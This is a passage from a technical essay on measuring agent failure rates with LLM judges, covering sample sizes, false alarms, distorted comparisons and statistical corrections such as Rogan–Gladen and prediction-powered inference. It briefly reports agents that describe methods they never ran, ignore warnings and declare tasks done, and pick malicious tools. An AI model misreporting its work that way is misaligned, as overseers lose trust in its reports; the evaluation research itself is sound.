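MAST has about 20 human-labelled traces, far too few to measure separate error rates for each mode, and their labels don't all follow the final list. If a mode occurs in 2% of traces, a random sample of 20 will contain no cases of it about two times out of three, and so will provide no information about the judge's sensitivity to that mode. To get ten real cases, people would have to label about 500 traces, which would take 250 to 330 hours at the pace of TRAIL's annotators.

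The false-positive rate is also hard to measure. If o1 raised no false alarms on 20 clean traces, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. The reported rate of a failure mode that occurs in 1% of traces could then be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean traces with no false alarms. This is why Dobi and colleagues size their validation samples mainly by how many harmless posts they need.

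The sample behind MAST's published scores may be even smaller. Six held-out traces would give 84 verdicts. If 13 of those were real failures, and o1 found ten of them and raised two false alarms, the results would match every published score for the judge with examples. Sets of 12 or 18 traces with the same proportions would also match, so the sample size remains uncertain. But if there were six traces, the 2.9% would come from two false alarms in 71 clean verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%.

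The sample must also resemble the traces that the judge will count. The human-labelled traces from the annotation rounds came from the first 150 that Cemri and Pan collected, which did not include the 400 open-weight runs. On those runs, 34% of o1's verdicts were "present", more than twice the share in the validation set, so they are a different kind of trace. Pinterest avoids this problem by using the same random procedure to choose the posts that people check and the posts that it counts.

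Running a second judge is a cheaper way to find unreliable counts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a 2026 study of agents' mistakes, used two judges to decide whether agents had taken unsafe actions. The judges disagreed more on this rare label than on any other, so the study gives its prevalence as a range. The range shows uncertainty that a single number would leave out, but the true rate can still lie outside it if both judges overlook the same actions.

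### Comparing two systems

Developers often count failures to compare two frameworks, two models or the same system before and after a change. The judge's errors can distort these comparisons even when the same judge labelled both sides.

A judge that misses real failures doesn't distort the ratio between two groups' failure rates if it raises no false alarms and misses the same proportion in each group, because both rates shrink by the same factor. With a sensitivity of 77%, for example, true rates of 4% and 1% become 3.1% and 0.8%, which is still four to one. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, a 2026 paper, uses a judge that missed many real cases but raised at most three false alarms in 200 checked trials. The paper therefore relies on its odds ratios and treats its overall rate of 10.91% as a minimum.

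This no longer holds once the judge raises false alarms. At the 2.9% false-alarm rate implied by MAST's figures, the same true rates produce measured rates of 5.8% and 3.6%, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.6. If the judge's error rates are the same on both sides of the comparison, its errors can hide a real difference but can create a false one only by chance.

If a judge makes more errors on one set of traces than on another, it can create a false difference in their failure counts. Trace length is an obvious possible cause of such uneven errors. By the averages in *DCFA* (2026), the hand-crafted Who&When logs have about six times as many steps as the algorithm-generated ones. In MAST, labelling an OpenManus trace costs 11 times as much as labelling an AppWorld trace, and Cemri and Pan attribute such cost differences mainly to length.

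Suppose a failure mode occurs in exactly 10% of the runs of two systems. System A's traces have 5,000 lines each, and system B's have 55,000. The judge finds 77% of the real cases in both. In a clean trace, each stretch of 5,000 lines has a 1% chance of containing something harmless that the judge mistakes for the failure:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases | 100 | 100 |
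| Real cases that the judge finds | 77 | 77 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 10.5% |
| False alarms | 9 | 94 |
| Reported rate | 8.6% | 17.1% |

System B appears to fail twice as often. A standard significance test would support this conclusion, because the gap is more than five standard errors. Labelling more runs would only make the developer more confident in it.

Labelling errors complicate the finding that OpenManus tends to repeat steps. The tendency may well be real, since longer runs have more room for needless repetition. But longer runs also have more repetitions that a judge could wrongly label as needless, and the failure count includes both the real and the mislabelled cases.

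The style of a trace can affect its labels as much as its length does. Cemri and Pan report that MetaGPT had 1.56 times as many verification failures as ChatDev on the same programming tasks, and they attribute the difference to ChatDev's separate testing and review phases. But those phases also add messages that look like checking, which could make o1 less likely to mark a failure even when the review was superficial.

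Suppose verification really fails in 20% of the runs of both systems. If o1 found 65% of the cases in ChatDev and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean traces, it would report failures in 14.6% of runs. If it found 90% in MetaGPT and wrongly flagged 6%, it would report 22.8%, which is 1.56 times as much. There is no evidence that o1 errs this way, but a validation score pooled across all the systems can't rule it out. In the same comparison, o1 found 60% to 68% fewer failures for MetaGPT than for ChatDev in the other two groups of modes. That gap is much harder to explain by the judge's errors alone.

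*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 percentage points ahead, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 4.6 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points ahead, and the same judge put it 12.7 points behind.

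This happened because the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. J is also the slope of the distortion formula, so a one-point change in the true rate changes the reported rate by J points. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. If Gemma had answered ten more questions per hundred correctly, its reported accuracy would have risen by about one point.

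MAST's published figures imply a J of 0.74 for o1, so a reversal as bad as the one in biology is unlikely, but close comparisons may still be wrong. Fiedler's other judge, Gemma 4, had J values of 0.64 and 0.67 for the two models in mathematics, yet its labels showed a gap of 3.8 points between them when there was almost none.

Comparing failed runs with successful ones has the same weakness, and in MAST the "fatal" modes also rest on very few cases. Cemri and Pan's percentages for ChatDev and MetaGPT are consistent with 38 failed runs and 22 successful ones. Not knowing when to stop appears in four of the failed runs and withholding information in two, and neither appears in a successful run. If those labels had been assigned to the 60 runs at random, all four labels for not knowing when to stop would have landed on failed runs 15% of the time, and both labels for withholding information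 40% of the time. A false-positive rate of 2.9% would produce, on average, about one false alarm per mode in 38 runs.

Changing the judge can also make it look as if the system has changed. Dobi and colleagues tested several models on the same posts with expert labels. For one of Pinterest's policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false-positive rate was 6 points higher. If 10% of posts broke that policy and those differences held, switching from Claude to Gemini would raise the reported violation rate by about 7 points. A developer who labelled last year's traces with o1 and this year's with GPT-5, the model in the MAST package's tutorial, could see a change of that size in the failure rate even if the system had stayed the same.

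## Studies of 2026 that count failures with a model judge

Several studies of 2026 tested a model judge by having people label between 40 and 200 of the same traces. In some, the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, while in others its agreement with people was little better than chance. One model produced both results on the same traces, depending on its instructions.

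### A judge that opens the files

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied single agents that carry out a research project from idea to written report. They made 100 tasks from published papers and ran eight combinations of model and supporting software on each, which produced 800 traces averaging 92 steps. They list 45 failure patterns under four root causes.

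Many of these failures are invisible in the final report, because an agent can describe a method that it never ran. The judge is therefore also an agent, which receives the code, logs, data files and report, and can run code. It must cite checkable evidence for every problem, such as a log line or an exact number, and a program sends thin analyses back for another attempt.

Three experts labelled 50 of the traces. Fei and colleagues compared their judge with a single call to Claude Opus 5, which received only the transcript:

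| Judge | Label | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single call | Failure pattern | 70.2% | 63.5% | 0.53 |
| Single call | Root cause | 78.8% | 72.1% | 0.62 |
| Agent with files | Failure pattern | 85.4% | 80.7% | 0.75 |
| Agent with files | Root cause | 91.0% | 87.2% | 0.83 |

The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another, so the agent came fairly close to their level of agreement. The agent's accuracy on patterns was 92.1%, but with 45 patterns that still means about 3.6 wrong verdicts per trace.

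These scores are probably a little high, because the experts had refined the definitions on the same 50 traces over five rounds, and a language model helped decide whether the judge and the experts had named the same pattern. The comparison can't show how much the files helped, because the single call also lacked the detailed rubric.

Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking and revising their own results. They attribute the failures to the models rather than the surrounding software because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations. But one judge labelled all eight, so a pattern that it reports too readily would also recur in all of them. The experts also found it harder to agree on failures of self-checking than on failures that leave a contradictory file behind. For this reason, Fei and colleagues treat one group of patterns, cognitive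 depth and adaptability, as less certain, but their main conclusion depends on much the same kind of judgment.

### One primary failure per run

In *Ask Your Advisor*, a learned controller called ARIA decides when a cheap model should get advice from a stronger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro applied MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs, marking every failure mode it found in each run and naming one as primary.

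People agreed with the judge on the primary failure mode in 35 of 40 traces (87.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%). The traces came from four setups, with ten from each. They agreed on all ten when the cheap model worked alone, all ten when it received advice at every opportunity, eight when the strong model did the work, and seven for ARIA.

The failure analysis focuses on the ARIA setup. On bug-fixing tasks, verification failures were the main problem in 86% of the cheap model's failed runs but only 34% of ARIA's. Ignoring another agent's input was the main problem in 58% of ARIA's failed runs. The paper concludes that well-timed advice exposes a second bottleneck, which is that the cheap model often doesn't act on the advice.

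The judge's disagreements with people mostly involved these same two kinds of failure. This is unsurprising, since a model that ignores a warning and declares the task finished has committed both, and the labeler has to choose which is primary. In the worst case, with three in ten of ARIA's labels wrong in the same direction, the shares would be 28% for ignored input and 64% for verification. The verification share would then be close to the 68% for advice given at random moments. Agreement on seven out of ten is too small a sample to rule this out.

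A different check supports the conclusion better. In every sampled run where the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track, the annotators confirmed that the cheap model received the warning and made no correction. Anyone can verify this from the trace without deciding which failure was primary.

The paper also compares its 17.3% for ignored input with 1.9% in MAST's own data. MAST's figure is a share of all labels, while the 17.3% appears to be a share of failed runs, so the gap is hard to interpret.

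### Broad categories and fine ones

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies debates, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. It labels 3,211 failed debates with six broad categories and about two dozen finer ones, and a debate can have any number of labels. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, first condensed each debate into a card of evidence and proposed short tags, and later steps sorted the tags into categories.

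Three annotators labelled each of 200 randomly chosen debates. Against their settled labels, the pipeline had an F1 of 0.91 on broad categories and 0.84 on fine ones. Agreement between annotators was 0.82 and 0.73, measured as the labels two people shared divided by all the labels either of them used. These figures convert to F1 scores of roughly 0.90 and 0.84, so the pipeline matched the settled labels about as well as the annotators matched one another.

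The score on the fine labels is more impressive than the score on the broad categories, because the broad categories are easier to guess. The pipeline found failures of recovery, such as ignoring a correction, in 94.9% of the debates, and failures of consensus, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. If its frequencies are right, a program that assigned the five most common broad categories to every debate, without reading any of them, would have an F1 of 0.77. Doing the same with the fine labels would give an F1 below 0.5.

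Pitre and colleagues also gave several models the whole debate and asked for the labels directly, which is how MAST's judge works. The models could sometimes recognise a broad category such as a consensus failure, but they struggled with finer labels that depended on which turn went wrong or whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

The paper mainly claims that failed debates differ from successful ones less in how many mistakes the agents make than in whether they recover. Premature consensus, for instance, appears in 71% of failed debates but in only 20% of 500 successful ones. However, the prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the prompt for successful ones asked for any errors without revealing the outcome. Pitre and colleagues noticed that this difference made communication errors appear more common in successful debates (34.6%) than in failed ones (18.4%),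 so they interpret only large gaps between the two groups.

Even the large gaps may be partly an effect of the prompts. In another experiment, one model labelled 152 pairs of debates without seeing the outcomes. Each pair had one debate that ended in a right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer to the same question. The model found premature consensus in 44% of these debates, split nearly evenly between right and wrong ones. This experiment used a stricter definition and nearly all its debates had at least three rounds, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a gap of 71% to 20% should not vanish so completely if it came only from the agents' behavior. When the model labelled premature consensus twice with nearly identical definitions, the two runs agreed at a kappa of 0.62.

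The gap between easy and hard labels is much wider in a benchmark by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*. It contains 1,000 synthetic agent traces, of which 497 are unsafe. Each unsafe trace has one label for the source of the risk, one for the failure mode and one for the resulting harm. Three annotators labelled 50 unsafe traces independently, and the table compares their answers and the models' with the reference labels:

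| Label | Categories | Blind guess | Annotators | GPT-5.4 | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk source | 8 | 12.5% | 84.7% | 33.6% | 46.8% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 7.1% | 67.3% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Real-world harm | 10 | 10.0% | 84.7% | 30.2% | 40.6% |

The best model is a small one trained to diagnose agent traces. GPT-5.4 was much better at telling safe traces from unsafe ones, with an accuracy of 73.7%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

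As in the advisor study, several labels can be true of the same trace. In one trace, the agent chose a malicious tool. Four judges recognised the trace as unsafe, but none named that failure mode. They chose broader modes instead, such as acting without confirmation, which is often also true of an agent that picks a malicious tool.

Li and colleagues accept that ambiguity explains part of the low scores, but point out that people still did far better than any model. However, the people were also given rules for choosing between plausible labels, such as picking the dominant unsafe behavior. The models' prompt lists the categories and requires exactly one of each, but omits those rules. Training a small Qwen model on 2,000 similar traces raised its failure-mode accuracy from 3.0% to 12.3%, nearly GPT-5.4's level. GPT-5.4 may therefore have scored low partly because it lacked the annotators'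 conventions.

An audit of social-science reproductions found a similar split, with 96% of the error types right but only 67% of the error sources. In ATBench, however, people found the source easier to label than the failure mode.

### Judges that disagree with one another

*MAESTRO* has no human labels in its main text to settle which judge is right. The study ran its failure analysis on three agent designs with several models, and GPT-4o-mini assigned each failure a cause. The published shares fit a total of about 376 failures:

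| Cause | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.6% |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.7% |
| Empty prediction | 16.0% |
| Exception, timeout or other | 8.8% |

The first two rows are the silent failures, which make up 75% of the total. The three judges that received only the final response and the correct answer had the same definitions, but they disagreed about a run in which the system apologised and explained that its tools could not answer the question. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the run an empty prediction, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled it a wrong fact. Such choices affect the 75% figure, because the paper counts wrong facts as silent failures and empty predictions as explicit ones. If all the empty predictions had been counted as silent, the share would have been 91%.

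The three judges also had no record of exceptions or timeouts, so a judge may count a run as a success when the system repeats the correct answer in an endless loop. Agreement among the judges would not fix this, since they all lack the same information.

*MAESTRO* also concludes that each model has a typical way of failing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing, and GPT-4o-mini returned confident but wrong answers. The first finding is easy to check because a program can count null outputs, but the second depends on a model judge, which was GPT-4o-mini itself.

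### A headline that followed from the order of the tests

The most thorough check of a judge is in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), which had twelve models, each working alone, solve school mathematics problems in eleven languages. The study otherwise used the usual method, with a fixed list of failures, one judge and a percentage for each category. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read 2,316 solutions, of which 1,546 were wrong.

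Beesetty wanted to measure what he calls Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a required part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. For example, it notes that a speed changes halfway through a journey and then calculates as if the speed were constant. A second category, Reasoning Drift, covers solutions that start correctly, then make an error that carries through the remaining steps.

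For each category, the judge either quoted evidence or wrote "none". A program then gave each wrong solution a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. It checked for Collapse first, so a solution with evidence of Collapse got that label even if it also matched other categories. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models.

The journey example fits both definitions, though, and so did many real solutions. In 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%), the judge quoted evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. When Beesetty tested for Drift first and changed nothing else, Drift became the most common failure for eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, the share of Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and it was the most common failure in three of them.

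He withdrew the ranking and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which doesn't depend on the order and ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. MAST's separate yes-or-no verdicts also avoid the problem. But when a judge must name one primary failure, as in *Ask Your Advisor* and ATBench, the model decides internally which failure takes priority, so nobody can reverse the order to see what changes.

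The only model whose ranking survived was Claude Sonnet 5, which was judging its own solutions. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with at least 30.5% for every other model. Its mistakes may be easier to classify, or the judge may read its own work differently. It isn't possible to tell which from this study.

### Two people agreed, and the judge did not

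Native speakers of the eleven languages then read 179 of the solutions. They agreed with the judge on whether the answer was correct in 97.8% of cases, a kappa of 0.93. For the 142 solutions they considered wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it:

| | People: Collapse | People: not Collapse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
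| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142, and kappa was 0.09. If the people were right, the judge's sensitivity was 73% and its false-positive rate was 62%. By the distortion formula, the reported rate would rise only from 62% to 73% as the true rate rose from 0% to 100%. These error rates are rough because Beesetty balanced the sample on the judge's own labels, but the rate reported by a judge like this gives almost no information about the true rate.

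Low agreement could also mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply. To test this, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 solutions without seeing the earlier answers. These second readers gave a definite answer for 121 solutions, on which the two readers agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Neither reader's agreement with the judge exceeded 0.094. Counting the 21 unclear answers as Collapse lowers the agreement between readers to 0.47, which is still far above either reader's agreement with the judge.

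Adding a second judge model would not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 at a kappa of 0.33, which might have looked like mild support, but its kappa with the human annotators was below 0.1. Qwen2.5-32B flagged far fewer solutions than the human annotators did and agreed with them less often than expected by chance.

Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the exact instructions the human annotators had received. Its kappa with the second readers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the 106 solutions where everyone gave a definite answer. It now labelled 44% of solutions as Collapse, close to the human annotators' 41% to 42%. Its kappa with its own earlier verdicts was only 0.20.

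The two sets of instructions differed in four ways. The original definition also covered details that the model had invented. The original prompt required the judge to search every solution for every kind of failure, which encourages a judge to find something. It also had no worked example, and it told the judge to compare the solution with the reference answer. The experiment changed all four at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The worked example plausibly did, since examples also raised o1's agreement with people in MAST's validation. But the people also saw this worked example, so they and the judge may have agreed partly because it led them to the same narrow reading.

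### A missing phrase counted as a reasoning failure

The judge labelled 1.81 times as many solutions Collapse as the first readers had. Beesetty traced much of the excess to two nearly identical problems about dogs with spotted puppies. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs have "13 puppies with spots" each, but the Bengali and Chinese translations omit "with spots". The reference answer of 801 out of 900, or 89%, counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted. Without the phrase, the text supports 99 out of 900, or 11%.

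All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages, and the typical answer in Bengali was 11%. The judge compared these answers with the reference and labelled 27 of 32 sampled solutions Collapse. Readers gave that label to 4 solutions in one round and 8 in the other. One reader wrote, unprompted, that the model had counted the puppies but treated them as unspotted because the problem did not mention spots.

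On the 85 solutions to the other problems, the judge labelled 56.5% Collapse and the people labelled 48.2%, a ratio of 1.17, but kappa was still only 0.18. The judge's errors largely offset each other, so a researcher who compared only the percentages would have approved the judge.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. If a program assigns labels by testing in order, reverse the order. If the most common category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
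2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample, and include the hard cases. His own first results covered only six languages, on which the models did best, and they showed nearly equal rates for the judge (62.1%) and the people (58.6%).
4. When the judge reports a failure more often than people do, read the cases responsible before publishing the difference as a bias.

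The first two take almost no effort. The third needs two human readers, because one isn't enough to tell whether the judge or the category is at fault. With only one round of readers, Beesetty would have concluded that the category was unusable.

His evidence covers only eight problem types, one category he devised and one original prompt. He also served as a reader for Telugu. He points out that poor agreement on individual solutions doesn't prove that a ranking of models would change, and 179 solutions are too few to test that.

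### Which labels held up

The table sets each study's easier label beside its harder one. The measures differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Traces | Human sample | Easier label | Harder label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fei and colleagues | 800 | 50 traces, three experts | Root cause: kappa 0.83 | Pattern: kappa 0.75 |
| *Ask Your Advisor* | Over 1,600 | 40 traces | Not measured | Primary mode: 87.5% |
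| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 | 200 traces, three annotators each | Broad category: F1 0.91 | Fine category: F1 0.84 |
| *MAESTRO* | About 376 failures | None in the main text | Not measured | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | 1,000 | 50 unsafe traces, three annotators | Safe or unsafe: 73.7% | Failure mode: 13.5% |
| Beesetty | 2,316 | 179 solutions, 142 of them read twice | Correct answer: kappa 0.93 | Collapse: kappa 0.09, or 0.64 with a new prompt |

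Judges did best when the label depended on a checkable fact, such as a correct number or a log that contradicts the report. They did worst in ATBench and with Beesetty's original prompt, where they had to classify the cause of a failure that fitted several descriptions.

Fei and colleagues used 45 patterns and Pitre and colleagues about two dozen, and both got fairly good agreement despite such fine categories. Both allowed several labels per trace and had the judge gather evidence before choosing any. Nobody has tested which of these features helps. Beesetty's judge also quoted evidence for each category, but its labels still differed from people's about half the time.

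## Correcting the counts with a human-labelled sample

Researchers who check a judge against human labels usually report the agreement and then publish the judge's raw counts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows by simulation that these counts can mislead even when agreement is good. In one simulated case, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 on yes-or-no labels. When the groups being compared did not differ, standard tests on the judge's labels still reported a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

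The same human labels can correct the counts. Suppose a failure mode is present in 5% of traces, and the judge has the sensitivity of 0.77 and the false-positive rate of 2.9% that MAST's published figures imply. It labels 1,642 traces and flags 108 of them (6.58%). The developer then picks 300 more traces at random, which both people and the judge label. A random sample rarely matches the average exactly, and this one contains 18 real cases instead of the expected 15:

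| | People: present | People: absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: present | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| Judge: absent | 4 | 273 | 277 |
| Total | 18 | 282 | 300 |

### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is the distortion formula solved for the true rate:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

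In the sample, the judge found 14 of the 18 real cases (77.78%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 282 clean traces (3.19%). The corrected rate is (6.58 − 3.19) / (77.78 − 3.19), or about 4.5%.

The correction only works if the judge flags real cases more often than clean traces, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. The reported rate also has to be at least as high as the false-positive rate, or the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, sets the corrected rate to zero when the reported rate is below the judge's false-positive rate of 3.2%.

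The most important condition is that the judge has the same error rates in the labelled sample and in the traces it counts. The sample does not have to be random or contain the usual share of failures. Lee and colleagues simulated labelled samples with true rates from 25% to 75%, while the true rate in the counted set stayed at 50%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but prediction-powered inference became biased.

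Judges find planted errors more easily than natural ones. If a developer measured a judge's sensitivity on errors planted in successful runs, because these are easier to collect than natural failures, the measured sensitivity would be too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported rate. With a false-positive rate of 2.9%, that would mean correcting the count for every MAST mode that o1 reports in fewer than about 29% of traces.

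### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human-labelled sample to measure the judge's average error directly, without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate:

estimate = judge's rate in the 1,642 traces − (judge's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

In the example this is 6.58 − (7.67 − 6.00), or about 4.9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2023, but survey statisticians already knew the same calculation as the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025).

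The corrected count is unbiased however bad the judge is, but only if the sample is drawn at random from the same pool as the counted traces and the developer doesn't adjust the judge's prompt after looking at the sample. Arawjo compares such adjustment to p-hacking, because it would make the judge look more accurate on the 300 labelled traces than on the rest.

The tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the judge a weight w:

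estimate = people's rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate in the 1,642 traces − judge's rate in the sample)

With w = 0 the judge has no influence, and with w = 1 the result is the same as before. In the example, the judge flagged a larger share of traces in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that failures are overrepresented in the sample. A weight of about 0.5 lowers the estimate from the human labels from 6.0% to about 5.5%.

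*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight. It is the difference between the share of flagged traces that contain the failure and the share of unflagged traces that do, multiplied by the share of all traces that only the judge labelled. For a failure mode present in 5% of traces, MAST's error rates give a weight of (0.583 − 0.012) × 1,642 / 1,942, or 0.48.

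### The margins of error

The three corrected results of 4.5%, 4.9% and 5.5% come from one sample, and another sample would give different ones. The formulas of Chen and colleagues give the 95% margin of error for each method, in percentage points:

| Method | Mode in 1% of traces | Mode in 5% | Mode in 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 human labels alone | ±1.1 | ±2.5 | ±5.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.9 | ±3.3 | ±5.0 |
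| Prediction-powered, untuned | ±2.2 | ±2.5 | ±3.9 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | ±1.0 | ±2.0 | ±3.6 |

The figures for the 5% mode are easy to check. For the human labels alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300), or 2.5 points. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate has three parts, one for each quantity in its formula:

- the reported rate: 0.066 × 0.934 / 1,642 = 0.000038
- the false-positive rate: 0.95² × 0.029 × 0.971 / 285 = 0.000089
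- the sensitivity: 0.05² × 0.77 × 0.23 / 15 = 0.000030

They add up to 0.000157. Dividing by (0.77 − 0.029)² gives 0.000286, and 1.96 times the square root of that is 3.3 points.

For the tuned method, Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective labels = human labels / (1 − ρ² × judge-only share of all traces)

In this example, ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's, is 0.423. The 300 labels therefore give the same precision as 300 / (1 − 0.423 × 0.846), or about 467, labels, which is a margin of ±2.0 points.

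The judge's raw count has the smallest margin, ±1.2 points around 6.6%, but that interval leaves out the true rate of 5%.

For this mode, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worse than using the human labels alone. It uses 300 human labels, but its margin of error is about what 167 would give without the judge. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the estimate beats human labels alone. With MAST's implied error rates and an unlimited number of judge-labelled traces, it does so only if the failure mode is present in about 8% to 65% of traces.

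They also give a rule for how many clean and failed traces to collect. In this example the rule gives about 250 clean traces and 50 with the failure, but that reduces the margin only from 3.3 to 3.2 points.

The tuned method saves human annotators from labelling about 167 traces. At the $12.66 per trace that TRAIL's annotators earned, that saves about $2,100, but o1's labels for 1,642 traces cost about $2,900. The method would be worthwhile with a cheaper judge or a more common failure mode.

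More precise estimates require people to label many more traces. Estimating a 5% rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,825 human-labelled traces without a judge, or about 1,050 with this judge and an unlimited number of judge-labelled traces. At the pace of TRAIL's annotators, labelling 1,050 traces would take roughly 530 to 700 hours. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning such studies.

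### Rare failure modes

For a failure mode that occurs in 1% of traces, the judge would flag about 60 of the 1,642 traces, and only about 13 of those flags would be right. Because the flags are so unreliable, the best weight for the judge's labels falls to 0.18, and combining them with the 300 human labels gives an estimate only about as precise as 345 human labels would give alone. The untuned method gives the judge full weight, which makes the margin of error twice as wide as it would be with the 300 human labels alone.

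Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, which for yes-or-no labels is a kappa of about 0.6, but not when ρ² is below 0.2. MAST's pooled kappa of 0.77 is well above 0.6. But if the judge had the pooled error rates on every mode, ρ² would be 0.42 for a mode that occurs in 5% of traces and 0.15 for one that occurs in 1%. A developer therefore has to check each mode separately, and the sample may be too small to check a rare one.

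Tuning can also hurt when there are few labels, because the developer has to estimate the weight from the same labels. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues show that the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 20 labels, the threshold is 0.24. Reusing the labels also tends to make the intervals too narrow. Using half the labels for the weight and the other half for the estimate fixes this but raises the threshold to 0.35.

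The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.65 at 5% prevalence, so it would pass. However, rare yes-or-no labels are far from normally distributed, and a random sample of 20 traces contains no case of a failure mode with 5% prevalence more than a third of the time. In those samples, the rate from the human labels, the estimated weight and the corrected rate are all zero. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels, but even 30 traces would contain no case about a fifth of the time.

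*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI output. Even after recalibration, the scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Adding them to a partly labelled set did not consistently make the estimates more precise, and the intervals were wider for every number of labels tested.

Human labelling gives a more precise estimate if people read a larger share of the flagged traces, where real cases are most likely, provided the developer records each trace's chance of being chosen and weights the results accordingly. In the example, a random sample of 300 would contain about 20 flagged traces. Reading 72 flagged and 228 unflagged traces instead would reduce the margin for a 5% mode from ±2.0 to ±1.7 points. For a 1% mode, reading every flagged trace would reduce the margin from ±1.0 to about ±0.7 points, although this figure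 is rough because the unflagged sample would usually contain one missed case or none. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a risk score to sample likely violations more often, then use weights to correct for this.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) dealt with an even rarer event, pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports. At about one case per thousand reports, false alarms would have far outnumbered real cases, so the study applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the reports selected by a first search, where the rate was about a thousand times higher. The correction can't recover cases that the first search missed.

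### Tests of the corrections

Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 human labels and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. All the corrections removed most of the bias, though the Rogan–Gladen estimate was still noticeably biased with only 20 labels. The intervals around the raw counts rarely contained the true rate, unless it was near the point where the judge's errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended, but their widths differed greatly. The tuned method's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the untuned method's. For the weakest judges, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned method's.

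They found the same order on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They used 10% of the votes for each pair of models, or about 40 to 50 votes, to correct a judge's estimate of how often Claude Opus 4 won. For some combinations of judge and models, the raw estimate's interval never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned method and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

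The tuned intervals were not impressive either, since the 40 to 50 human votes alone would have given an interval about 0.25 wide. Lee and colleagues found something similar on the same site, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Calibration on another system

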